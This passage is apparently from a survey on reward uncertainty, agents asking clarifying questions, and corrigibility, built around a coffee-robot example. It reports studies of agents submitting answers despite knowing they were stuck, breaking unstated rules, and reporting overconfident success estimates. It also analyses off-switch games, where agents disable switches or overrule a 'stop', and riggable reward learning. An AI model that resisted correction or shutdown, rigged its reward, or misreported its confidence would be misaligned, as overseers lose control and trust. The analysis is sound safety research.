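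*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles reduced reward hacking, especially when their members came from separate pretraining runs, but some of it remained because all the members made similar mistakes. These shared errors do harm when they favour a particular response. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that an error that raises the scores of all responses to a prompt equally doesn't change which one wins.

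Disagreement is also an unreliable warning when the estimates share an error. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces an action's score when an ensemble's value estimates or human annotators disagree about it. The method assumes that the error in the reward is never large where measured uncertainty is small. Suppose five reward models all learn from the ceiling camera in the coffee robot's office. If the robot parks on a stain and hides it from the camera, all five models wrongly score the floor as clean, and the error produces no disagreement among them.

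An agent can also act only when all its candidates recommend the same action. *TATIC* (2026) uses a simple version of this rule for a robot that works alongside a person. The robot's planner proposes two possible next targets and checks each against the state of the task and the steps so far. If only one passes, the robot treats the target as clear. If both pass, it treats the task as ambiguous, which affects whether it queries the person. For the coffee robot, penalties of 10 and 90 both favour the short route if the chance of a spill is below 3.3 percent, and both favour the long route if it is above 30 percent. Between those values the two penalties favour different routes, so the robot would stop. The rule doesn't account for how much is at stake. The robot would stop even at a 4 percent chance of a spill, when the short route would do at most 0.6 worse on average than the long one.

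A statement of doubt in words is the easiest representation for a supervisor to use. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot compares how much each feature varies across a person's demonstrations with how much it varies when simulated agents care about it or ignore it. The robot then names the features it can't classify, with a sentence such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and requests more demonstrations that take them into account. The sentence alone isn't a decision rule. The agent still has to wait for a reply or avoid actions that depend on the feature, and a language model may write such a sentence and then do neither.

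### What an answer is worth

In the usual office, the short route causes a spill one time in ten. If $c$ is equally likely to be 10 or 90, the short route is worth 7 or −1, an average of 3, so if the robot doesn't ask, it should take the long route, which is worth 5. If it asks, it is equally likely to learn that $c$ is 10 and take the short route for 7, or that $c$ is 90 and take the long route for 5, an average of 6. The robot should therefore ask if the penalty for bothering the supervisor is less than 1, which is the penalty for one step.

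In general, the value of a perfect answer is

$$\mathbb{E}_r\Big[\max_{\pi}V_r^{\pi}\Big]-\max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}_r\big[V_r^{\pi}\big],$$

the average value of choosing after the answer minus the best average value of choosing before it.

Now suppose the robot replaces the two possibilities with their average of 50 and treats it as exact. It still values the short route at 3 and the long one at 5, so it makes the same choice if it can't ask. But because it has no doubt left, it expects no answer to change its choice and values every question at zero. Averaging is therefore harmless for an agent that maximises expected value and must act at once, but an agent that could ask loses the benefit of asking.

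Doubt justifies a question only if the answer could change what the robot does. If $c$ is either 40 or 60, the long route is best in both cases, so the robot has no reason to ask which is correct. It only needs to know whether a spill is worse than 30 extra steps, and a supervisor can answer that more easily than they can give a value for $c$.

Regan and Boutilier use this idea to choose questions. Their program asks whether the reward for one action in one state is above a certain number. It picks rewards that are very uncertain and that come up often under its current policy or under the policy against which its regret would be largest. In random MDPs with 50 unknown rewards, it found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. By then it had removed only about a third of the original uncertainty, measured as the total width of the rewards' possible ranges. A method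 that always asked about the widest range removed 84 percent of the uncertainty but reduced regret more slowly. In a larger problem about sharing computing resources, with 900 state-action pairs, the regret-based program asked about only 12 percent of the pairs. However, the simulated users in these tests answered every question correctly, which real users wouldn't do.

Even a modest rate of wrong answers can make asking worthless. If the coffee robot's supervisor is wrong one time in five, the question is worth 0.2 instead of 1. If they are wrong one time in four, it is worth nothing, because even after hearing "10" the robot has no reason to prefer the short route. This matters for specification uncertainty, since people who haven't worked out what they want are likely to give unreliable answers. A correct answer remains useful on later trips, however, so if the robot makes 20 such trips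 before anything changes, one reliable answer is worth 20.

### How often language-model agents ask

Experiments with language-model agents rarely penalize questions, but they do measure how often agents ask and how much asking helps. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) introduced three to five gaps into each of 300 programming and database tasks, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" without saying how short a quick stop is. Agents could ask another language model questions, and it supplied the missing information if a question addressed one of the gaps. The researchers kept only tasks that models almost never solved by guessing. The table shows how often a model solved a task in at least one of three attempts, and the share of gaps it asked about.

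| Model | Database, full information | Database, had to ask | Gaps asked about | Programming, full information | Programming, had to ask | Gaps asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 67% | 2% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 67% | 1% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 85% | 5% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 69% | 9% | 35% |

The drop looks so large partly because an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. An agent with a 61 percent chance of asking about each of four gaps would ask about all four only 14 percent of the time. But most of these models missed well over half the gaps, often for different reasons. The GPT models usually acted on a wrong belief without noticing that anything was missing. In 45 percent of one category of Claude's failures, Claude recognised in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted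 an answer anyway.

How often agents ask depends heavily on the model and the kind of task. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed information from tasks in three existing benchmarks. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 81 to 97 percent of trials, while Gemini 3 Flash asked in half the trials on one benchmark and in none on another. On tasks that required choosing between many tools, asking raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 42 to 74 percent and Claude Opus 4.5's from 47 to 78 percent, though both had solved every task when the instructions were complete. Vague wording could mislead an agent more than a missing detail. An agent that read "the file" often picked a file confidently, whereas deleting the phrase could lead it to notice that information was missing.

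Agents also tend to ask late. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models on incomplete office tasks. Gemini 3 Flash never asked a question. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of sessions, and its first question came on average 43 percent of the way through its actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 percent of sessions, and its first question came on average 50 percent of the way through. By then, an agent may already have done a lot of work based on a wrong guess.

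The software around a model can change how often it asks. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 48 tasks, each with a complete version and six incomplete ones, and combined each model with four harnesses, the programs that manage a model's context and tools. Averaged over the incomplete versions, agents asked in 8.5 to 10.7 percent of runs with three of the harnesses and in 26.6 percent with the fourth.

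When the goal was missing, agents completed 14 percent of the tasks. When a constraint was missing, such as a rule against reading certain data, they completed 78 percent, about as many as with full instructions, but every completed run broke the unstated rules. Huang and colleagues did not answer the agents' questions. They estimated the benefit of asking by replacing each run that contained a question with the same agent's results with full instructions. By this estimate, asking would have raised success by 24 percentage points for missing goals but only 3 for missing constraints.

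The result for constraints is partly due to the test, which may give an agent no sign that a constraint exists. But real supervisors also leave constraints unstated. An agent is more likely to ask about a missing goal than a missing constraint, because only the missing goal stops its work.

Agents can also persist after they have noticed a problem. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave agents coding tasks with obstacles that only outside help could remove. In nearly every run that needed help, the agent gathered enough evidence to show this, yet 34.0 percent of these runs used up their whole budget. Giving agents a tool for requesting help reduced that share to 6.7 percent.

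Telling a model to ask is not always enough. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that prompted models either asked about every query or asked vague questions that didn't recover the missing information. Their training method therefore gives separate rewards for asking when a query is ambiguous and for getting a reply that makes the right answer more likely. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a bonus of 0.3 for each relevant question, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a reward for the share of missing details it found. The trained model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with programming and vice versa, so the model hadn't just memorised what to ask in one field. However, a reward for good questions is also a proxy, and its quality depends on the list of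 missing details it is based on.

### Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

An agent that asks when its confidence is low needs that confidence to reflect its chance of being right. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 100 tasks, then had a second agent built on the same model review each solution and estimate the chance that it was correct.

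| Model | Average estimate | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced the typical gap between confidence and success from 42 to 30 percentage points for GPT-5.2 Codex, and from 37 to 24 for Claude. GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount whether or not the solution worked, and statistically rescaling its original estimates was much more accurate. Claude's and Gemini's estimates fell more for faulty solutions, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

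Claude's estimates during the work were no more informative. The average fell from 58 percent a quarter of the way through to 17 percent at three quarters, and it fell slightly more in the runs that succeeded. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), a November study of eight models that control simulated bodies, found that confidence rose instead but was also unreliable. Late in a task, average confidence exceeded accuracy in all eight models. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, get better estimates by fitting a simple model to features of the agent's whole run, so developers don't have to rely on the agent's own estimate.

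An agent can't tell when to ask from its chance of success alone, even if that estimate is perfectly calibrated, because a low chance may mean that the task is hard, in which case the supervisor's answer won't help. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, therefore has the agent score and explain two things at each step: its confidence in the next action and how incomplete the request seems. The agent asks when the incompleteness score passes a threshold. On household tasks, half of them incomplete, this improved a combined measure of missed and unnecessary questions by 73 percent over a single confidence score, averaged over five models. However, a fixed threshold ignores how much the answer matters, so the agent may ask about a detail that changes nothing.

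Language models detect vague instructions to some degree. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), GPT-4.1 had to choose puzzle pieces from a partner's instructions. Each step towards vaguer wording reduced its accuracy by about 21 percentage points and spread its probabilities more evenly across the pieces. So for this kind of ambiguity, acting on the doubt is harder than detecting it.

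### What a useful expression of doubt contains

The coffee robot could ask its supervisor, "I don't know how much you mind spills. Is a spill worse than 30 extra steps? If so, I'll take the long corridor. Otherwise, I'll take the short one." This is more useful than "I am 60 percent confident," which gives the supervisor nothing to correct. The supervisor can see from it that the robot is unsure of the penalty for a spill, not the chance of one, and can answer with a yes or no. Because the message also describes the actions that depend on the answer, the supervisor can judge whether the question deserves any thought.

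The robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask* names a feature when it asks but doesn't explain what it would do differently, so a person has to guess how much their demonstrations matter. Pu and colleagues found that poor questions were common, mostly because agents packed several into one. A language model judged that GPT-5.2 had asked at least one badly constructed question in 97 percent of the trials where it asked any.

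An agent can write such a message only if it has worked out how its plans depend on the answer. The message is therefore a better test than a confidence score of whether the agent understands its own doubt. The supervisor can also check the message against what the agent does next. If the agent takes the short corridor after being told that spills are worse than 30 steps, its knowledge of the task is not the only problem.

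### The cost of being asked

People delegate tasks to save time and attention, so an agent that keeps asking questions may defeat the purpose. Pu and colleagues list three drawbacks of asking: it interrupts the user, it delays the work until the user replies, and it erodes trust if the agent does it too much. Trinh and colleagues similarly note that using an agent that asks fifty questions per task would be slower than doing the work by hand.

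One reply is that an agent should weigh the burden of interrupting its supervisor when it decides whether to ask. If it asks only when an answer is worth more than the interruption, it will ask rarely when the supervisor is busy and the stakes are low. Claude Sonnet 4.5 already adjusts in this direction. Pu and colleagues told it either that the user was sitting with it, waiting to answer, or that the user was very busy and should not be disturbed over minor details. It asked 266 questions in 300 trials in the first case and 124 in the second. Asking improved progress on the task by 25.6 percentage points in the first case and 16.7 in the second, so the agent kept about two thirds of the benefit with less than half the questions.

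Agents often can't identify the gaps in a task at the start, so asking all their questions then won't reliably prevent later interruptions. When Trinh and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 on database tasks, it asked about 61 percent of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11 percent when it had to ask without exploring. An agent can better save its supervisor's attention by reusing answers across similar tasks and, where an action is easy to undo, by making a guess and reporting it. The supervisor then has to respond only if the guess is wrong. Deleting a file or sending an email is hard to undo, so an agent should be more willing to interrupt before such actions.

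These replies work for doubts the agent has represented. If the coffee robot considers only penalties of 40 and 60, it values a question about spills at zero, even if the supervisor doesn't mind spills at all. The constraints missing from Huang and colleagues' tasks pose a similar problem, because an agent can't estimate the value of asking about a rule it has never considered. Expectation alignment covers some such rules, but only if the agent has a model of what the supervisor believes. If it has no such model, the supervisor has to be able to step in when the agent sees no reason to ask.

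## Whether doubt about the reward makes an agent accept correction

A supervisor can step in only if the agent lets them. An agent that maximises a fixed reward usually earns nothing once it is off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. As Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people modify it or shut it down. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argues that doubt about the reward can make an agent corrigible, because a person who reaches for the switch probably knows something about the reward that the agent doesn't.

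### The off-switch game

The off-switch game is an assistance game with a single decision. A robot is considering an action whose value to a human is $U$. The human knows $U$ and the robot doesn't. The robot can act at once, bypassing the human, or switch itself off for a value of 0. It can also defer by announcing the action and waiting for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the coffee robot finds old papers where the cup should go and considers throwing them away. Throwing them away is worth 4 if the supervisor wants them gone and −6 if the supervisor wants to keep them, and the robot thinks both equally likely. Acting is therefore worth −1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers, the supervisor allows the action when it is worth 4 and stops it when it is worth −6, so deferring is worth 2 on average.

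In general, deferring to a human who knows $U$ and chooses correctly is worth the average of $\max(U,0)$, and

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0).$$

The inequality holds because $\max(U,0)$ is never below $U$ or 0, so its average can't be below the average of $U$ or below 0. The gain from deferring is the smaller of what the good cases add to the average (here $0.5\times 4=2$) and what the bad cases would take away (here $0.5\times 6=3$). It is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, and zero if the robot is certain which it is.

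People also make mistakes. If the supervisor gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, deferring in the example is worth $2-5e$, so it remains the best choice until the error rate reaches 40 percent. The table shows how this threshold falls as the robot becomes more confident that the action is worth 4.

| Robot's confidence | Acting | Deferring, no mistakes | Gain | Error rate at which deferring stops being best |
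|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1 | 2 | 2 | 40% |
| 90% | 3 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 14% |
| 99% | 3.9 | 3.96 | 0.06 | 1.5% |
| 100% | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0% |

A robot that is certain about the reward gains nothing by deferring, and it expects to lose if the supervisor might make any mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise proves that a robot without uncertainty will disable its switch when the human is only partly rational.

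Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also analyse a person who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the gain from deferring is

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C).$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows an action of value $U$, $\pi'$ is the slope of $\pi$, and $C$ is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose on average if the person overruled it at random. The first term is large when the robot has a lot of doubt and the person is more likely to allow better actions. If the person's choice did not depend on $U$, the slope would be zero and the robot would learn nothing about $U$ from being switched off.

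An agent can be right to refuse to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not let the child turn it off. They also warn designers against simply adding doubt about the reward. In their simulations, the robot was most useful when its doubt matched the evidence it had, and the loss from extra doubt grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

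### Mistaken answers and costly questions

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that even a small chance of human error can make an agent stop deferring. In its example, a robot assistant is deciding whether to book a hotel for its user, Alice, and thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Deferring to Alice is worth 40.5 if her answer always reflects her preferences, but less than 40 if she gives a misleading answer more than about 1.2 percent of the time.

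If Alice's answers are misleading 2 percent of the time, the robot in this example loses nothing by listening to her, but it will book the hotel whatever she says. Deferring differs from learning because the robot gives up the option of ignoring the answer when it defers. Neth points out that the usual theorem on the value of information therefore supports listening to people but not obeying them.

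Even the argument that an agent should listen assumes that it maximises expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. Agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes sometimes prefer to avoid free information because it might mislead them. Designers may want this caution for other reasons, as with the Lavaland robots, which plan for the worst case.

A robot can refuse to defer even when its beliefs are correct. If 40 is a fair estimate and Alice is wrong 2 percent of the time, booking without asking is better for her on average. The danger is that the robot would reason the same way from a bad prior. Neth therefore objects that the game replaces the problem of writing the right reward with that of choosing the right prior, which may be just as hard.

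Freedman and Gleave's *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (2022) finds that an agent can stop deferring after small changes to any of three assumptions: that the game is played once, that the human is rational, and that feedback is free. The last assumption matters because a robot that is 99 percent confident gains only 0.06 by deferring, as the table above shows, so losing 0.1 to an interruption is enough to make it act alone.

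### A wrong prior or a wrong reward function

An agent with plenty of doubt may still ignore correction if it doubts the wrong thing. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows this in a model based on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the type of assistance game behind the off-switch game.

A robot can follow a safe plan worth 1 or a risky plan worth $2-52\theta$. Only the human knows whether $\theta$ is 0 or 1, so the risky plan is worth either 2 or −50. In one robot out of ten, a programmer entered the wrong sign, so the robot calculates the risky plan's value as $2+52\theta$. This robot is just as unsure about $\theta$ as the others, but it values the risky plan at 2 or 54. Both values are higher than those of the safe plan and shutting down, so no instruction from the human can change its choice. Robots with this error therefore lose 50 in the half of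 their games where $\theta$ is 1, or 5 percent of all games, which lowers the average by 2.5. The other games earn at most 2 each, so the human loses on average whatever they do.

The theorem about deferring doesn't apply here, because it assumes the robot's beliefs about the reward are correct. Carey notes that a wrong prior has the same effect as a wrong sign. If the coffee robot believes that throwing the papers away is worth either 2 or 4, it is uncertain about the value but certain that the action is good, so it will treat any "stop" as a mistake.

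Carey then tries several repairs. The first is to hard-code the robot to shut down on command. The human can then ask for the safe plan and shut down any robot that starts the risky one, which earns 0.9 on average. But if a faulty robot can reach the same outcome by a route where the command doesn't work, it takes that route. A large reward for shutting down makes even a correct robot shut down, so it does nothing useful. Another repair gives the robot, on shutdown, exactly the reward it expected from continuing. It then has no reason to avoid the button, but also no reason to protect it, so it would dismantle the button for a benefit as trivial as reusing the parts.

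These failures come from treating the prior or the reward function as exact. The faulty robot assigns zero probability to its formula having the wrong sign, so it cannot interpret the human's command as evidence of that error.

### Fully updated deference

Doubt also tends to shrink as an agent learns. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised the problem of fully updated deference, in which an agent has learned all it expects to learn from people and its doubt gives it no further reason to defer to them. Even before then, an agent has a reason to avoid being switched off if it expects to make better decisions than people once it has finished learning.

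Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognise part of this problem. In their game, the human's decision is the only source of information about $U$. They write that if there are other sources, the robot may disable its switch, learn from them and then decide. For example, suppose the supervisor gives the wrong answer about the papers 10 percent of the time, so deferring is worth 1.5. If the robot can learn the right answer for certain by reading the supervisor's email, it can get 2 by reading it and deciding for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) restates the conditions for deference and includes the lack of another source.

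Some doubt about the reward may remain because no observation could settle it, but the agent then acts on the average of its candidate rewards. According to a LessWrong comment on *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, uncertainty matters only while the agent can still learn something about the utility function.

Defenders of assistance games reply that a fully updated agent is dangerous only if it has learned the wrong reward. If its prior included the true reward and its model of people was right, it now knows what they want, and overruling a mistaken "stop" is good for them. This is correct, so the harm again comes from treating a wrong prior or human model as exact. But the problem remains, because people want an off switch mainly in case the designers got something wrong.

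Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. The AI has a reason to listen when people tell it which colour they like, but not when they object to paperclips.

A prior that gives the truth even a small probability is much better than one that rules it out. Suppose the coffee robot has read everything it can and puts the chance that the supervisor wants to keep the papers at only one in 10,000. It also believes the supervisor answers wrongly 1 percent of the time. After one "stop", the chance that the supervisor wants the papers rises to about 1 percent, so the robot still expects to gain 3.9 by throwing them away. After a second "stop", the chance is about 50 percent, and the robot leaves the papers alone.

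This calculation treats the two answers as independent. If the robot thinks the supervisor is irrationally attached to old paper, it expects them to keep saying "stop" and learns little from further repetitions.

### When the agent sees what the human does not

So far the human has known the value of the action. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, study what happens when each side has information the other lacks. In their main example, an assistant has obtained code for deleting files from a person's computer. Only the person knows the computer's operating system version, and only the assistant knows whether the code is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely, and the table gives the value of running the code in each.

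| Computer | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always defers, the person can't tell which code it has. A person on version 1.0 refuses, because running the code is worth −1 on average, and a person on version 2.0 agrees, because running it is worth 2 on average. The overall average is 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and defers only when the code is new, the person can infer that any question is about new code, and the overall average rises to 1.75.

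Both players in this game are rational, want the same thing, and have correct models. The assistant bypasses the switch because its choice between asking and acting gives the person information they otherwise lack. Its failure to defer therefore doesn't come from treating the prior or the human model as exact.

Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without losing value if the human knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything relevant that the human knows. When each knows something relevant that the other doesn't, giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always defers when the human knows only the first digit of the version number, but acts alone on one type of code when the human knows the full number.

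An assistant that could tell the person everything it had seen could always defer. If it can share only part of what it has seen, allowing it one more possible message can make it defer less often.

The person gains on average from the assistant's behaviour in these games. But if the payoffs leave out something the person values, such as having a say in what happens to their files, the person might prefer a different assistant to the one that maximises the payoffs.

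### Broader priors and deference without doubt

One response to these failures is to give the agent a richer model of the reward, with more features to be uncertain about. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) recommend this in *Should Robots be Obedient?* because they found that a robot whose model omits features of the reward obeys less than it should, while one whose model includes irrelevant features obeys more. In the long run they want robots to decide intelligently when to obey, because a robot with a perfect model does better than one that always obeys. Until then, they prefer robots to err on the side of obedience.

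They also suggest a test in which the robot follows orders for a set period and checks whether its model predicted them. If the model didn't, the robot obeys from then on. Carey replies that the test relies on other parts of the robot working correctly. If the robot's software doesn't distinguish a good action from a bad one, the robot will seem to predict the human's orders perfectly, then carry out the bad action every time.

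A broad prior is also hard to compute with. In the AXRP interview, Hadfield-Menell concluded that researchers should invest heavily in methods for estimating uncertainty, especially about utilities. *The Veto Variable* conjectures that real agents are more often settled on their goals than uncertain about them. If so, these methods would be of little use unless training first produced agents with the right kind of doubt.

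The alternative is to make the agent accept correction whether or not it doubts its reward. Carey proposes a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that can override the rest of the system. Even when its prior or reward is wrong, the system should have no incentive to remove or avoid the module and a slight incentive to keep it.

Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the agent five separate utilities in order of priority: deferring to people, preserving their access to the off switch, telling the truth, having little impact, and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on a lower utility can make up for a loss on a higher one. A coffee robot built this way would leave the papers alone after one "stop", however sure it was that the supervisor was wrong. Nayebi proves that such an agent is corrigible in a single round of the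 partially observable game and extends the guarantees to several steps.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to modify a goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts updates, also without relying on doubt.

These methods avoid the problem of fully updated deference, but someone still has to define what counts as deferring or as access to the switch. If the definition covers only the button on the robot's back, the robot may still keep people from reaching it by locking the door of the room it works in. Making an agent neutral about its switch is also hard. *The shutdown problem* (2024) proves three theorems which suggest that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to keep the button from being pressed, or to get it pressed, even when they lose something by doing so.

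### Influencing what there is to learn

In the off-switch game, $U$ is fixed before the robot moves, so the robot can learn $U$ but can't change it. Many learning systems don't have this property. If an agent's reward will be whatever a person says it is, the agent can gain by influencing what the person says. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses agents that learn a reward while they are already trying to maximise it.

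They describe a learning process as a rule that gives the probability of each reward function $R$ after a complete history $h$. The process is *uninfluenceable* if it amounts to learning a fact about the environment $\mu$, so that

$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid \mu)\,P(\mu\mid h).$$

The agent's actions may affect how much it learns about $\mu$, but not which reward is right in each environment. A process is *unriggable* if, starting from any point in the history, the average reward function the agent expects to end up with is the same whatever policy it follows. Otherwise it is *riggable*.

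In the paper's example, a child will become a banker or a doctor, depending on the answer from the first parent they ask. The banker's reward is easy to earn and gives 10, while the doctor's gives 1. The kind of learning process depends on what the child expects the parents to say.

| Expected answers | Learning process | Effect of choosing a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Both say banker or both say doctor, with equal probability | uninfluenceable | none, because both answers reveal the same fact |
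| Each says banker or doctor, independently and with equal probability | unriggable but influenceable | decides the career if the parents disagree, but the child can't tell in advance which way |
| The mother says banker and the father says doctor | riggable | decides the career |

In the last case, the child asks the mother and gets 10. Suppose asking her also has a penalty of 1 under either reward. The child still asks her, because 9 is more than the 1 from asking the father. Yet asking the father would have been better by 1 for both a future banker and a future doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the reward functions of any riggable process can be relabelled to produce this kind of waste, where the best policy is certain to do worse than another policy under every reward the agent might learn.

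A riggable process can also give an agent a reason not to ask. In a gridworld version of the example, the agent knew that both parents would say doctor. As long as it asked neither of them, its reward was an even mixture of the banker's and doctor's rewards, so it went straight for the banker's money. It scored 4.9 under the mixed reward and −0.1 under the doctor's reward.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. An unriggable process can still be influenceable, but if the set of possible environments is large enough, there is an uninfluenceable process with the same average rewards after every history, so the two lead to the same optimal behaviour.

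This equivalence offers limited reassurance, because the matching process may learn strange rewards. For the child with independent parents, one such process gives 1.5 times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's when both parents say banker. Unriggable processes can also produce bad behaviour. Suppose a coin toss decides which colour an agent plays at chess, and the agent is rewarded if that colour wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two rewards but not the colours, so that it is rewarded for losing. Each reward still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable, but the agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

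The child rigs the answer because the rule makes the first answer right by definition, not because the child believes anything false about the parents. Under that rule, the child has nothing to be wrong about. If the child instead took each answer as evidence about which career would suit them, asking only the mother would give them less information and no advantage.

Armstrong and colleagues show that any learning process can be made uninfluenceable by tying the reward to what would have happened under some fixed policy. They compare three instructions about a reward written in an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward that somebody will write there in an hour can write the reward itself. It can't do this if the instruction refers to what somebody wrote an hour ago, and it gains nothing by doing so if the instruction refers to what somebody would have written if the agent had never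 been switched on. In the gridworld, an agent whose reward depended on what the mother would have said went straight to the doctor's stethoscope and scored 0.9.

Ruling out rigging makes correction harder. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want to prevent rigging have to settle a great deal in advance. An agent that accepts every correction as its new reward has a reason to influence the people who correct it. Treating corrections as evidence about a fixed reward removes that reason, but the agent may then decide that the evidence is mistaken. Neth notes that a robot's proposal can change what a person prefers, so the reward may not stay fixed, and the robot again has a reason to steer the person.
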